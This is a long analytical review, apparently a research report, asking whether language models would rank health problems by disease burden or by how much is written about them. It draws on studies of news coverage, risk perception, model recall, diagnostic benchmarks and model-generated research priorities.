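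Judging by the research record, a model that learned its health priorities from the medical literature would probably rank cancers and neurological disorders too high, and maternal and neonatal disorders and respiratory infections too low. It might also overrate COVID-19, because the papers from 2020 and 2021 remain in the corpus although the burden has fallen. If a model's ranking differs from the burden ranking in other ways, the volume of research is probably not the reason.

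A model whose priorities correlate well with disease burden overall could still be relying on how often diseases are mentioned, because the research literature partly tracks burden. Ischaemic heart disease causes far more DALYs than peptic ulcer and also receives far more research money, so a model that ranks heart disease first could be using either burden or research attention. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and breast cancer are a more informative pair. In American figures for the mid-2000s, the lung disease caused more than twice as many DALYs as breast cancer but received less than a tenth of the research money.

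## Does news coverage follow what people die of, and do people's beliefs follow the news?

Training corpora contain news as well as research papers, and journalists choose their subjects for different reasons than scientists do. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared how often newspapers report each cause of death with death statistics. Psychologists have also studied whether people who read these newspapers misjudge what people die of. Their work is the closest human parallel to the frequency hypothesis, because most people learn about most diseases from what others say or write. Nearly all of these studies measure harm in deaths rather than DALYs.

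### What newspapers report

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the contents of two US newspapers with death statistics. In a passage that *Charting Death* quotes, they report that the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long. They also write that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. That ratio seems too high, because national rates in a related study by the same research group give about 92, but on either figure disease received far less coverage than its share of deaths.

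For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues went through 184 issues of the daily newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, from 1975. The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. It reported 49 deaths from heart disease, 36 from tornadoes, and none from diabetes or breast cancer. Across 40 causes, the correlation between the number of deaths reported in the newspaper and the logarithm of the true number was only 0.33.

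National publications showed a similar pattern two decades later. Frost, Frank and Maibach (1997), in *Relative risk in the news media*, compared each leading cause's share of deaths over a year with its share of the text about mortality. For every cause they tested, the two shares differed significantly. Tobacco got 23% of the text it would have had if coverage were proportional to deaths.

The most recent large comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023. The team counted articles about each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of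 deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Accidents had similar shares of deaths (7.8%) and of that paper's coverage (9.7%). Coverage differed little among the three outlets despite their different politics.

The terrorism ratio is inflated because the count of news stories includes those about terrorism in conflicts, while the death count includes only the 16 deaths in the United States (Acisu, 2025, *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a methods document with the same title as the article). The search terms for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so some of those stories are about attacks that killed nobody. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the homicide ratio further, because homicide victims are often young. If a homicide takes four times as many years of life as the average death, the ratio falls from 43 to about 11, which is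 still a large excess.

Acisu's other checks are more relevant to training text. The main count excludes articles that mention a cause only once, which often removes at least half of them. Among the causes with little coverage, stroke, cancer and kidney disease lose the most articles, because obituaries tend to mention them only once. A training corpus contains those obituaries, so it may be slightly less skewed than the published shares. Acisu repeated the count with more than 200 American outlets and found similar results, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19. Acisu also compared the coverage with deaths worldwide and found almost no coverage of malaria and tuberculosis. For a benchmark of world burden, that gap may matter more than the excess of homicide stories.

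Coverage also responds little to changes in what people die of. A 2025 study by Calvin Isch, described in CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*, found that newspapers amplify sensational risks and neglect chronic disease. According to Our World in Data, the study also found that changes in death rates account for a tiny fraction of changes in coverage. Research papers showed a similar lack of response to changes in burden.

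### Two errors in people's estimates

Lichtenstein and colleagues tested how well people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic group they regarded as unusually well informed. Participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely. The students picked the right cause in 71% of the pairs and the League members in 77%. Some of the mistakes were large. For example, only 42% of the students chose asthma over tornadoes, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

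Comparing pairs cannot show which of the two causes people have misjudged, so the researchers asked other students to estimate the yearly number of deaths from each cause. As a guide, they told one group the true figure for a single cause, motor vehicle accidents (50,000 deaths). The table shows some of that group's average estimates. The last column is the estimate for each cause divided by the typical estimate for a cause with the same true number of deaths, which the researchers took from a curve fitted to all the estimates.

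| Cause | True deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 0.85 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 1.62 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 0.68 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
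| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

The estimates contain two separate errors. One is compression, meaning that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68. The students typically overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that killed more.

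The other error, vividness, appears between causes of similar size. Fire and drowning killed the same number of people, yet the students' estimate for fire was almost twice as high. Homicide killed only slightly more people than falls did, but their estimate for it was more than three times as high. The causes above the curve were mostly dramatic, and most of those below it were what the researchers called "quiet killers", such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. The vividness error is relative. The students underestimated homicide in absolute terms, because compression lowered their estimate, but they underestimated falls and diabetes far more.

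Discomfort with very large numbers does not explain the compression. When the researchers asked other students how much more common one English word is than another, the answers matched the true ratios well and showed no compression. People see far more words than deaths, which may be why they judge word frequency better.

### Does the news cause the errors?

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed much of what they found to the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had introduced in 1973. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when examples are memorable for some other reason, and heavy news coverage is a likely one.

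Their data partly fit this account. The number of deaths reported in the Eugene paper correlated with the vividness errors in the students' estimates at nearly 0.6, higher than any of the seven other measures they tried. Combs and Slovic also found that people gave higher estimates for causes that newspapers covered more. In the pair comparisons, however, newspaper counts were not a consistent predictor once the analysis included people's own reports of what they had heard about and experienced. Those reports are hard to interpret, because someone who believes a disease is common may also assume they have often heard of it.

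More recent surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. Times Higher Education's *shock headlines induce horror* describes a survey in which people were more likely to see a hazard as dangerous if it had been in the news more often, but the survey covered only eight hazards. Our World in Data cites a 2024 poll in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may have worried them, but people who are already worried or live in dangerous areas also have more reason to follow it.

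A stricter test compares the news with other explanations. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, turned four accounts into numerical predictions of which cause or disease people would choose in a pair:

- People count the cases they can remember among family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how easily the name comes to mind. The researchers measured this by counting mentions in a German newspaper archive, and in a second study by how fast people recognised the name.
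- People have a roughly accurate sense of the true frequencies, which random error pulls towards the average.
- People know only the typical frequency of a broad category, such as accidents or diseases.

German students then judged pairs from the American list of causes, a list of cancers and a list of infections. Across 736 pairs, predictions based on remembered acquaintances and those based on roughly accurate knowledge were each off by about 20 percentage points from the actual share of people choosing each answer. Predictions based on ease of recall were off by 27 points, and those based on categories by 29. Predictions based on newspaper counts did well only for cancers, where their rank correlation with people's choices in the first study was 0.80. For infections, the correlation was −0.25.

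The two best accounts tied, but the one based on accurate knowledge starts from the true figures, so it can never predict that most people will choose wrongly. Most people did choose wrongly in 199 of the pairs, and the account based on remembered acquaintances predicted 162 of those mistakes, though it also predicted 74 majority mistakes that people did not make. The cases people knew of personally were also a better guide to the truth than newspaper counts, especially for cancers and infections. Deaths in a person's own circle are rare and serious enough that people probably remember a relative's heart attack as well as they would a relative's murder.

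Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether compression needs a special cause. Random error alone tends to produce it when two measures agree imperfectly. They showed this by reversing the analysis, starting from people's estimates instead of the true numbers. Among causes with high estimates, the true numbers were lower on average, so common causes now seemed overestimated. Random error did not account for everything, but it leaves much less reason to blame newspapers for compression.

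Newspaper counts are a crude measure of what any one person has read or seen. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, therefore asked 85 Swiss students how many deaths from each cause they could recall from news, films and novels, and separately how many among people they knew. The students' estimates of deaths in Switzerland had a correlation of 0.87 with the cases they recalled among acquaintances and 0.38 with those from the media. Adding the media cases to the personal ones made predictions of the students' choices worse. The students evidently discounted much of what they had seen in the media. They recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from it, but their median estimate for Switzerland was 15 a year, and the true figure was zero.

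This is good evidence against the simple claim that people estimate deaths by counting news stories. The media may have more influence on beliefs about the rest of the world, because the students were judging their own country and could reasonably ignore foreign floods. Few of them would have known anyone whose experience could inform an estimate for malaria. None of these studies varied what people read, which would directly test for an effect of the news.

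Feelings had more influence when Pachur and colleagues asked how much public money should be spent to save one person from each cause of death. Dread of a cause affected the answers at least as much as cases among acquaintances did. The median was 200,000 francs for cancer and 25,000 for heart disease, although heart disease killed more people. People's priorities can therefore differ from burden in ways that their estimates of frequency do not reveal.

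Explaining the bias to people did not help them correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some students that publicity and memorable cases distort judgments of how common different causes of death are, and asked them to improve on earlier answers that had been badly wrong. About 54% of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% for students who had received no explanation.

### Should the news match the death statistics?

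Journalists can object that people don't read newspapers to learn how many people die of each cause. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data accepts that a newspaper reporting this every morning would soon go out of business. A comment in Nieman Lab (2019) on an earlier version of the comparison asks how much there can be to say about kidney disease, the most neglected cause in that version, to an audience that expects updates every minute. News also helps people act. A murder may call for an arrest or a change in the law, and an outbreak that has killed ten people may later kill thousands.

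These reasons justify some of the mismatch, and Our World in Data does not argue that coverage should be proportional. But preventability cannot explain why tobacco, one of the most preventable causes of death, received less than a quarter of its proportional share in 1997. Novelty does not explain everything either. Death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen dramatically over recent decades, but Our World in Data argues that readers hear little about it. Meanwhile, in 23 of 27 Gallup polls since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the previous year, although it fell a great deal over the whole period.

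Readers' interests also partly explain the mismatch between coverage and deaths. The earlier comparison, republished in the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), included Google searches as well as coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Cancer accounted for 37% of the searches but only 13–14% of the coverage, so people wanted to know more about it than the papers' coverage reflected. Heart disease made up only 2–3% of both searches and coverage.

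Whether editors had good reasons for running a story matters little for a language model, because the story enters the training corpus either way. Readers know that newspapers select unusual events and can allow for this, as the Swiss students seem to have done with floods. A model might learn to do the same from the many texts that explain this selection, but it could not learn it from the number of stories alone.

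### What to expect from a judge that learns from text

The evidence that people rely on acquaintances more than on news does not apply to language models, which have no acquaintances. Models learn about personal experience from what people have written about it, but they have also been trained on mortality tables that most of the students had not read. Compression and vividness therefore need separate tests in models, and they would mean different things.

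One pair from the American study shows both errors. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 106. The study's regression line, which reflects their general tendency to underestimate large ratios, predicted an average of about 1,000. That tendency accounts for the drop from 102,000 to 1,000. The remaining shortfall, a factor of nearly ten, is specific to this pair, which compares a dramatic poisoning with a familiar disease of old age.

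Any judge with uncertain knowledge is likely to show compression, because guessing closer to the average is sensible. A model that did so would not necessarily be relying on how often it had seen each disease mentioned. If compression affects all causes alike, it leaves their order unchanged, so it would appear in figures or budgets but not in rankings. Suppose three diseases have burdens of 100, 10 and 1, and a model divides money in proportion to the square root of burden. It would rank the diseases correctly but give them about 71%, 22% and 7% of the money, whereas their shares of the burden are 90%, 9% and 1%.

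Tests that ask for figures also need to choose any example in the question carefully, because it can shift the answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave one group of students the figure of 50,000 deaths on the roads as a guide, and another group the figure of 1,000 deaths from electrocution. The group given the larger number had higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

Vividness errors are more informative about the frequency hypothesis because they can change the order of causes. If a model relies on how often causes are mentioned, then among causes with equal burdens it should rank those with more text higher, and its errors should grow with the difference in text. The direction of the error depends on which text influences the model most. The research literature would probably lead such a model to rank cancer too high, but American news, which gives cancer far less coverage than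 its share of deaths, would lead it to rank cancer too low. Both would probably lead it to rank heart disease too low.

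## Do language models know more about much-studied diseases than about burdensome ones?

To rank health problems by burden, a model needs rough estimates of how many people each one kills or disables. If models learn more about the diseases that scientists write about most, they could misjudge the others because they have less information about them. A model's knowledge of a disease is still separate from the priority it gives that disease.

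Researchers have mostly tested models' knowledge, by checking what models recall about a subject, whether they diagnose diseases correctly, and which people and places they associate with illness. The results suggest that models recall more about heavily documented subjects, though the effect is much weaker in some of the largest models. It is still unclear whether the volume of research on a disease predicts a model's knowledge of it better than burden does, because even the broadest test of diseases reports no comparison between the two.

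### How recall depends on the amount of text

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program looked up each reference in databases and scored how much of the title, authors, year and other details was right. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with 94.4% of the program's ratings and found no invented references that it had accepted as real.

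For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the results fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for the unknown amount of training text about it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the quality the curve predicts for three model sizes.

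| Parameters | 1.2 million works | 10,000 works | 32 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance, of which size accounted for 42 percentage points and frequency for the other 18. By the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in model size improves recall as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works on the topic.

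The gap between common and rare topics is wider at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, because the smallest models do badly on everything. It narrows only once recall of the common topics is close to perfect. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model they tested, to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rural dropout topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data.

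That largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores barely correlated with the number of works (0.02), whereas the median correlation among the 38 models was 0.55. For a model this strong, scarce text may matter only for very obscure subjects, and few diseases on the GBD list are that obscure. Schmallenbach and colleagues found 8.6 million links between articles and 180 causes, an average of almost 48,000 per cause.

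The proposed explanation is interference. A network stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so their representations overlap and disturb one another. A concept that appears often in training has a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference to obscure it. The curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, a model asked for ten works on climate change can choose the ones it remembers best from 1.2 million, while on rural dropout it has only 32 to choose from. This difference may account for some of the apparent effect of frequency.

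Within topics, small models recall mainly the famous papers. The genuine papers recalled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But exact references are unusually hard to recall, so the coefficients may not carry over to facts about disease. Many more texts mention that malaria kills young children than give the volume and year of any particular malaria paper.

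### A test across 175 diseases

In a March 2026 talk, Corpas, who also led the counts of trials and papers for individual diseases, presented a test of this idea on diseases themselves. The test involved 10,500 queries to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, across 175 diseases and ten domains of knowledge, such as causes, diagnosis and health systems. That works out at one query per model for each disease and domain.

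Publication volume and "semantic structure" together explained 66.6% of the variance in the models' performance. Semantic structure is how the research on one disease relates to research on others. Corpas, Freidin and colleagues (2026), in *Three Dimensions of Neglect*, define one such measure, semantic isolation. They used a language model trained on biomedical text to convert each of 13.1 million abstracts into a list of numbers representing its content, then averaged the lists for each disease. The farther a disease's average is from those of the 100 most similar diseases, the more isolated the disease is. The 17 neglected tropical diseases (infections that mainly affect poor people in hot countries) are 40% more isolated than the other diseases.

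Corpas concludes that models answer less accurately about diseases that scientists have studied less. How well the result supports this depends on what the "alignment score" used to rate performance measures, and Corpas's account of the talk does not define it. (The "Equity Alignment Score" in *Three Dimensions of Neglect* rates how well the research of biobanks, which store biological samples and health data, matches disease burden, not how well models answer.) If experts marked the answers against clinical guidelines, the result would be strong evidence that a lack of research on a disease makes models less accurate about it.

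If the score instead measures how closely an answer resembles the published abstracts, publication volume would predict the score even if a model knew two diseases equally well. A correct answer about a disease with 100,000 abstracts will probably resemble their average, because together they cover most of what is known about it, but a correct answer about a disease with 200 abstracts, most of them on a single drug, might not. Semantic structure would also partly describe the same abstracts used to score the answers.

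The average scores of the six models differed by only 0.003. Corpas takes this to mean that the bias comes from training data the models share. But the models come from five developers and span more than one generation, so the similar scores could also mean that the scoring method is insensitive to differences in accuracy.

The summary also doesn't say whether the analysis included burden as a rival predictor. Diseases with more burden tend to have more papers, so an effect of one could be mistaken for an effect of the other. Suppose that accuracy depends only on the number of papers, with a correlation of 0.8, and that the number of papers has a correlation of 0.6 with burden. Accuracy will then have a correlation of about 0.48 with burden, even though burden has no influence of its own. Similarly, paper counts could correlate with accuracy because of an effect of burden. An analysis would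 have to include both to separate their effects.

Models may score lower on some diseases partly because researchers know less about those diseases. Corpas notes that schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, still has only one drug after 40 years. A question about the best alternative treatment may have no good answer. Corpas also reports that models can do well on the basic biology of a neglected disease and badly on its diagnosis and on health systems. If the score does reflect accuracy, this pattern is more worrying than poor results on everything, because a doctor who tests a model on the biology may then trust it too much on diagnosis and health systems.

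### Diagnosing tropical diseases

If models know least about the diseases that researchers neglect, they should do especially badly at diagnosing tropical infections. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) asked models for the most likely diagnosis in 52 patient descriptions from an earlier dataset on these diseases. Google's Gemini Ultra was right 61.5% of the time, while other work had reported about 90% for leading models on US medical licensing questions. The researchers see this as evidence that models are unfamiliar with tropical diseases.

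The two figures are hard to compare because licensing questions are multiple-choice and these cases were not. The researchers also gave the cases to seven specialists from several countries, who could not look anything up. Gemini did better than both the combined score of the best five and their majority verdict. It did worse only when a case counted as solved if any of the five got it right. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases at least as much as gaps in the model's knowledge.

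The results for individual diseases are also hard to explain by research attention alone. Gemini did best on diseases that are widespread or have distinctive symptoms, such as HIV, rabies and two neglected tropical diseases, trachoma (an infection that causes blindness) and yaws (a disfiguring skin infection). It did badly on tuberculosis, a heavily studied disease with a large burden, whose symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses. It also did badly on avian influenza, which most of the experts recognised. Gemini's performance seems to have depended more on how easily a disease can be identified from its description than on how much has been written about it.

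Later results from Brazil are similar. *Beyond English benchmarks* compared models' performance on 219 tropical disease cases with their performance on a larger set of Brazilian cases.

All three models in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) diagnosed the tropical cases at least as accurately as the full set, in both Portuguese and English. In Portuguese, for example, DeepSeek-R1 got 60.1% of the tropical cases right, compared with 54.1% of the full set. This is probably because training corpora contain plenty of text about dengue, Chagas disease and the other infections involved. A disease can be neglected relative to its burden and still have enough written about it for a model to recognise it.

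da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, in *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, used hospital records of 24 real patients, half with Chagas disease and half with visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection of the internal organs. In tests from 2024, GPT-4o included the right disease among its five suggestions in all 12 Chagas cases and in 10 or 11 of the 12 leishmaniasis cases, depending on the prompt. The prompts made the task easier by telling the model to act as a specialist with advanced training in neglected tropical diseases.

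Meditron, a model with extra training on medical papers and guidelines, had the lowest score in that study, between 17% and 25%. MedLM, Google's medical model, also did worse than Gemini Ultra on the 52 tropical cases. Differences in size and age between the models could explain both results, but neither result suggests that training on more medical literature is enough to improve a model's knowledge of neglected diseases.

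Models also compare well with health workers in poor countries. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), all five models outscored local doctors and nurses on questions from frontline care. Gemini-2 beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The evaluators seem to have preferred the models' longer, more structured answers, so the gap in knowledge is probably smaller than the gap in scores. The models' answers in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, were only slightly worse than those in English.

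In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), every model scored lower on managing chronic diseases than on preventing infectious ones, although chronic diseases include some of the most studied conditions. One explanation in the paper is that guidelines for infectious diseases are clearer. If a test's questions are harder for some diseases than for others, lower scores on those diseases may not mean that a model knows less about them.

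### Which patients models associate with a disease

Burden also depends on who gets a disease. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tested whether models learn this from how often texts mention a disease together with a particular group of people. They worked in three steps:

1. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases occur near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in The Pile, an English training corpus of 825 gigabytes.
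2. They measured how likely models found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They averaged the results over ten wordings and ranked the groups for each disease.
3. They compared both rankings with the real prevalence of disease in each group. Official US survey data were available for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of groups that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five groups form ten pairs, so seven agreements and three disagreements give a τ of 0.4.

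The first models tested, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile, so the counts covered all of their training text. Their rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence. The rankings usually matched the text counts somewhat better, especially for gender, but still weakly. The Pile mentions White people more often than any other group with 87 of the 89 diseases, yet the models often ranked Black people first. Larger models generally followed the counts less closely than smaller ones, and agreement was no better for the diseases that appear most often in The Pile. Among models with other training data, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, no τ exceeded 0.35 and the median was −0.05. Neither later training to make models helpful nor extra medical text fixed the problem.

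These figures probably overstate the models' ignorance, because the example sentence is about which group makes up most of the patients, while the survey data give prevalence, the share of each group that has the disease. Suppose 15% of Indigenous Americans and 10% of white Americans have a disease, and there are 60 times as many white Americans. Prevalence is higher among Indigenous Americans, but there are 40 white patients for every Indigenous one. A model that correctly favoured "patients are usually white" would still be wrong by the benchmark. The counts also contain errors, because the program could not tell "white" people from "white" blood cells.

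*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, published by Docking, Li and colleagues in May 2026, avoids the first problem by comparing shares of patients in model-written cases with shares of real patients. The researchers had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason step by step before answering, write 36,000 short case histories of American patients with 18 conditions. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study had found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4, so the newer models were no better. The result may not hold for current leading models, which have advanced a good deal since these two.

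If models followed the number of mentions, we would expect them to have written too many white patients, at least if their training text resembles The Pile. They seem instead to have learned what writers single out as notable about a disease. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning referred to a condition being "more prevalent in" some group but never included figures.

Part of the error may also come from how the question was asked. Both models exaggerated the majority gender's share. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model always describes the most typical patient, all its patients will be women, even if it would give the correct percentage when asked. Docking and colleagues did not ask the models for the percentages directly, which would have helped show whether the models had the wrong figures or were just describing typical cases.

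### Errors about places

Models have better, though uneven, knowledge of where health is worst. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates and surroundings of places around the world and asked them to rate each place's infant mortality on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. The rank correlation with real rates ranged from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. These results are fairly strong for models from 2023 and early 2024, and they indicate that models know more than a little about the health of poor countries.

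Among the remaining errors, the models tended to rank places in south and south-east Asia too low for infant mortality. The models also ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, even though they could give the populations of those areas when asked. Lehmann and colleagues found the same gap between stating figures and using them in comparisons. A model with both errors could underestimate neonatal disorders, the second largest cause of burden, because it would underestimate both the number of babies and the risk to each.

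Models' general knowledge varies by region in a similar way. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall based on Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on content about Africa and Asia. The paper attributes this to a lack of text about those regions in training corpora. North American content makes up 78% of the test, so the overall score hides most of the gap.

However, less text does not always lead to worse performance. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* covers 4,917 cases in ten languages. Results were consistent across the languages, although 43% of web pages are in English and only 1.0% are in Czech. Models can evidently apply what they learn in one language to questions in another. But Gemini Ultra's accuracy on the 52 tropical cases fell from 61.5% to 46.0% in French, so this ability may vary with the model or the task.

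### Which diseases the benchmarks cover

Most of what developers know about their models' medical knowledge comes from benchmarks, whose coverage also doesn't match disease burden. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) sorted 56 medical benchmarks by the chapters of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Musculoskeletal disorders appear in 16 benchmarks, skin diseases in 15, respiratory diseases in 14 and cancers in 13. No benchmark covered the chapters on conditions that begin around the time of birth and on developmental anomalies. The closest GBD causes, neonatal disorders and congenital anomalies, together account for about 8% of the world's burden.

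The coverage doesn't simply follow research either, since musculoskeletal disorders received far less than their share of the money in the Japanese grants. Counting benchmarks also doesn't account for how many questions each one contains. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) counts individual test items, about 18,700 of them. Depression accounts for 2.0% of the items, which matches its share of the world's burden, and anxiety for 3.7%, almost twice its share. Infectious diseases account for only 2.7%, although some respiratory infections may be listed under another heading. In the GBD, lower respiratory infections, diarrhoeal diseases, malaria and HIV/AIDS alone cause about 9% of the burden.

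Benchmarks designed for global health can inherit the same skew from their sources. *From Knowledge to Inference* (2026) introduces GlobalHealthAtlas, a set of public health questions in 17 languages based mainly on World Health Organization documents. The paper acknowledges that these documents over-represent well-funded diseases. A model could therefore do well on such a test and still know little about diseases that receive less funding.

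Maternal and neonatal disorders would be among the most useful conditions for separating the effect of disease burden from that of the amount of research, because they cause a large burden and get less than their share of papers. One recent study, *Large language models and child mortality*, tested four chatbots on the leading causes of death before the age of five, including prematurity, birth asphyxia and malaria, and found their medical information largely accurate. It did not ask the same chatbots matching questions about cancer or other heavily researched diseases, so it cannot show whether they know less about newborn conditions than their burden would warrant.

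## What do language models put first when asked to set health priorities?

Tests of knowledge don't show which health problems a model would put first. The direct way to find out is to have models rank diseases or risk factors and compare the ranking with DALYs or deaths. A search of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no study that does this, and none that gives models the task Lichtenstein and colleagues gave students, which was to choose the likelier of two causes of death. The search was short and did not cover news sites or forums, so such studies may exist.

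The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked models to do similar tasks, such as ranking research priorities for one disease, distributing test kits or dividing a national budget. Most compared the models' answers with something other than disease burden.

### Lists of concerns and research priorities

*Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to asking models an open question about which health problems matter. It examines the health concerns that models list for different Asian American groups. For Asian Americans in general, the lists consist mostly of diseases, such as hepatitis B, osteoporosis, cancer and diabetes. For Hmong Americans, they include refugee trauma, cultural practices and limited health literacy. The Hmong American lists would be hard to score against the GBD because many of their entries are not diseases or injuries.

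The models also did not consistently mention that Vietnamese and Cambodian women have unusually high rates of cervical cancer. This one omission is weak evidence about the models' priorities, but a model that relied on how writers usually describe a community might well mention familiar themes and leave out a disease that is unusually common there.

Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026), in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity to list the 20 greatest research priorities for improving the treatment of a disease, in order of importance. They requested separate lists for cancer, HIV, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease in July 2025. To compare two tools, they matched each of the first tool's top ten priorities with the most similar entry in the second tool's top 20. A program scored the similarity of the two texts,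 with a maximum possible score of 1.

The average agreement score between the tools' lists was 0.73. Agreement was highest for cancer (0.79) and lowest for COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease (both 0.69). Gemini's lists were the most similar to the other tools' lists. Comparisons that included Gemini averaged 0.741, and the rest averaged 0.714. DeepSeek's lists were the least similar, averaging 0.706, compared with 0.738 for comparisons without DeepSeek.

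DeepSeek and Perplexity differed the most. The score was 0.66 when the researchers looked for Perplexity's priorities in DeepSeek's list, and 0.68 the other way round. DeepSeek tended to emphasise technical medicine, while Perplexity emphasised patient care and public health. For Alzheimer's disease, only DeepSeek listed gene editing and drugs against the protein tau, and only Perplexity listed support for caregivers and better delivery of care. For HIV, DeepSeek's distinctive entries included engineered antibodies, and Perplexity's included combining HIV care with other health services. The contrast remained three weeks later and when the researchers reworded the request. Perplexity is a search service that feeds web pages to language models, so its emphasis may come from the pages it finds rather than from a model's training.

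The similarity scores barely reflect how the tools ranked priorities, even within a disease. A match between one tool's first priority and another's twentieth counted as much as a match between two first priorities. Two tools could therefore have nearly perfect similarity scores but rank different priorities first.

The researchers chose the four diseases themselves, so the study cannot show which disease a model would put first. They wanted common diseases, both infectious and non-infectious, that affect rich and poor countries. Yet three of the four (HIV/AIDS, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease) are outside the 15 largest causes of burden in GBD 2023, and the fourth, cancer, is a whole Level 2 cluster. Researchers who choose the diseases for a test can introduce the same preference for well-known diseases that the test should detect.

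Two earlier studies compared a model's research priorities with human judgment more directly. Garry and colleagues describe one in which researchers asked ChatGPT to list priorities for ageing research. The researchers found the list compelling but concluded that people would need to interpret it closely.

The other study is Song, Adeloye and colleagues' *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*. Eighty experts proposed 163 research ideas, and 42 experts then scored them on five criteria. The experts' leading priorities included stronger health systems, faster production of vaccines and treatments, and better international cooperation. ChatGPT separately produced 14 ranked priorities. Song and colleagues report both "striking similarities and clear differences". They found ChatGPT's priorities more theoretical and the experts' closer to recent practical experience. Garry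 and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that a model can largely replicate an expert exercise.

Agreement with experts would not show that a model's priorities follow disease burden, because experts' priorities can differ from it too. The comparison also doesn't show how models or experts would rank pandemics against conditions such as stroke or back pain, because they were asked only about pandemics.

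### Sending test kits where the lead is

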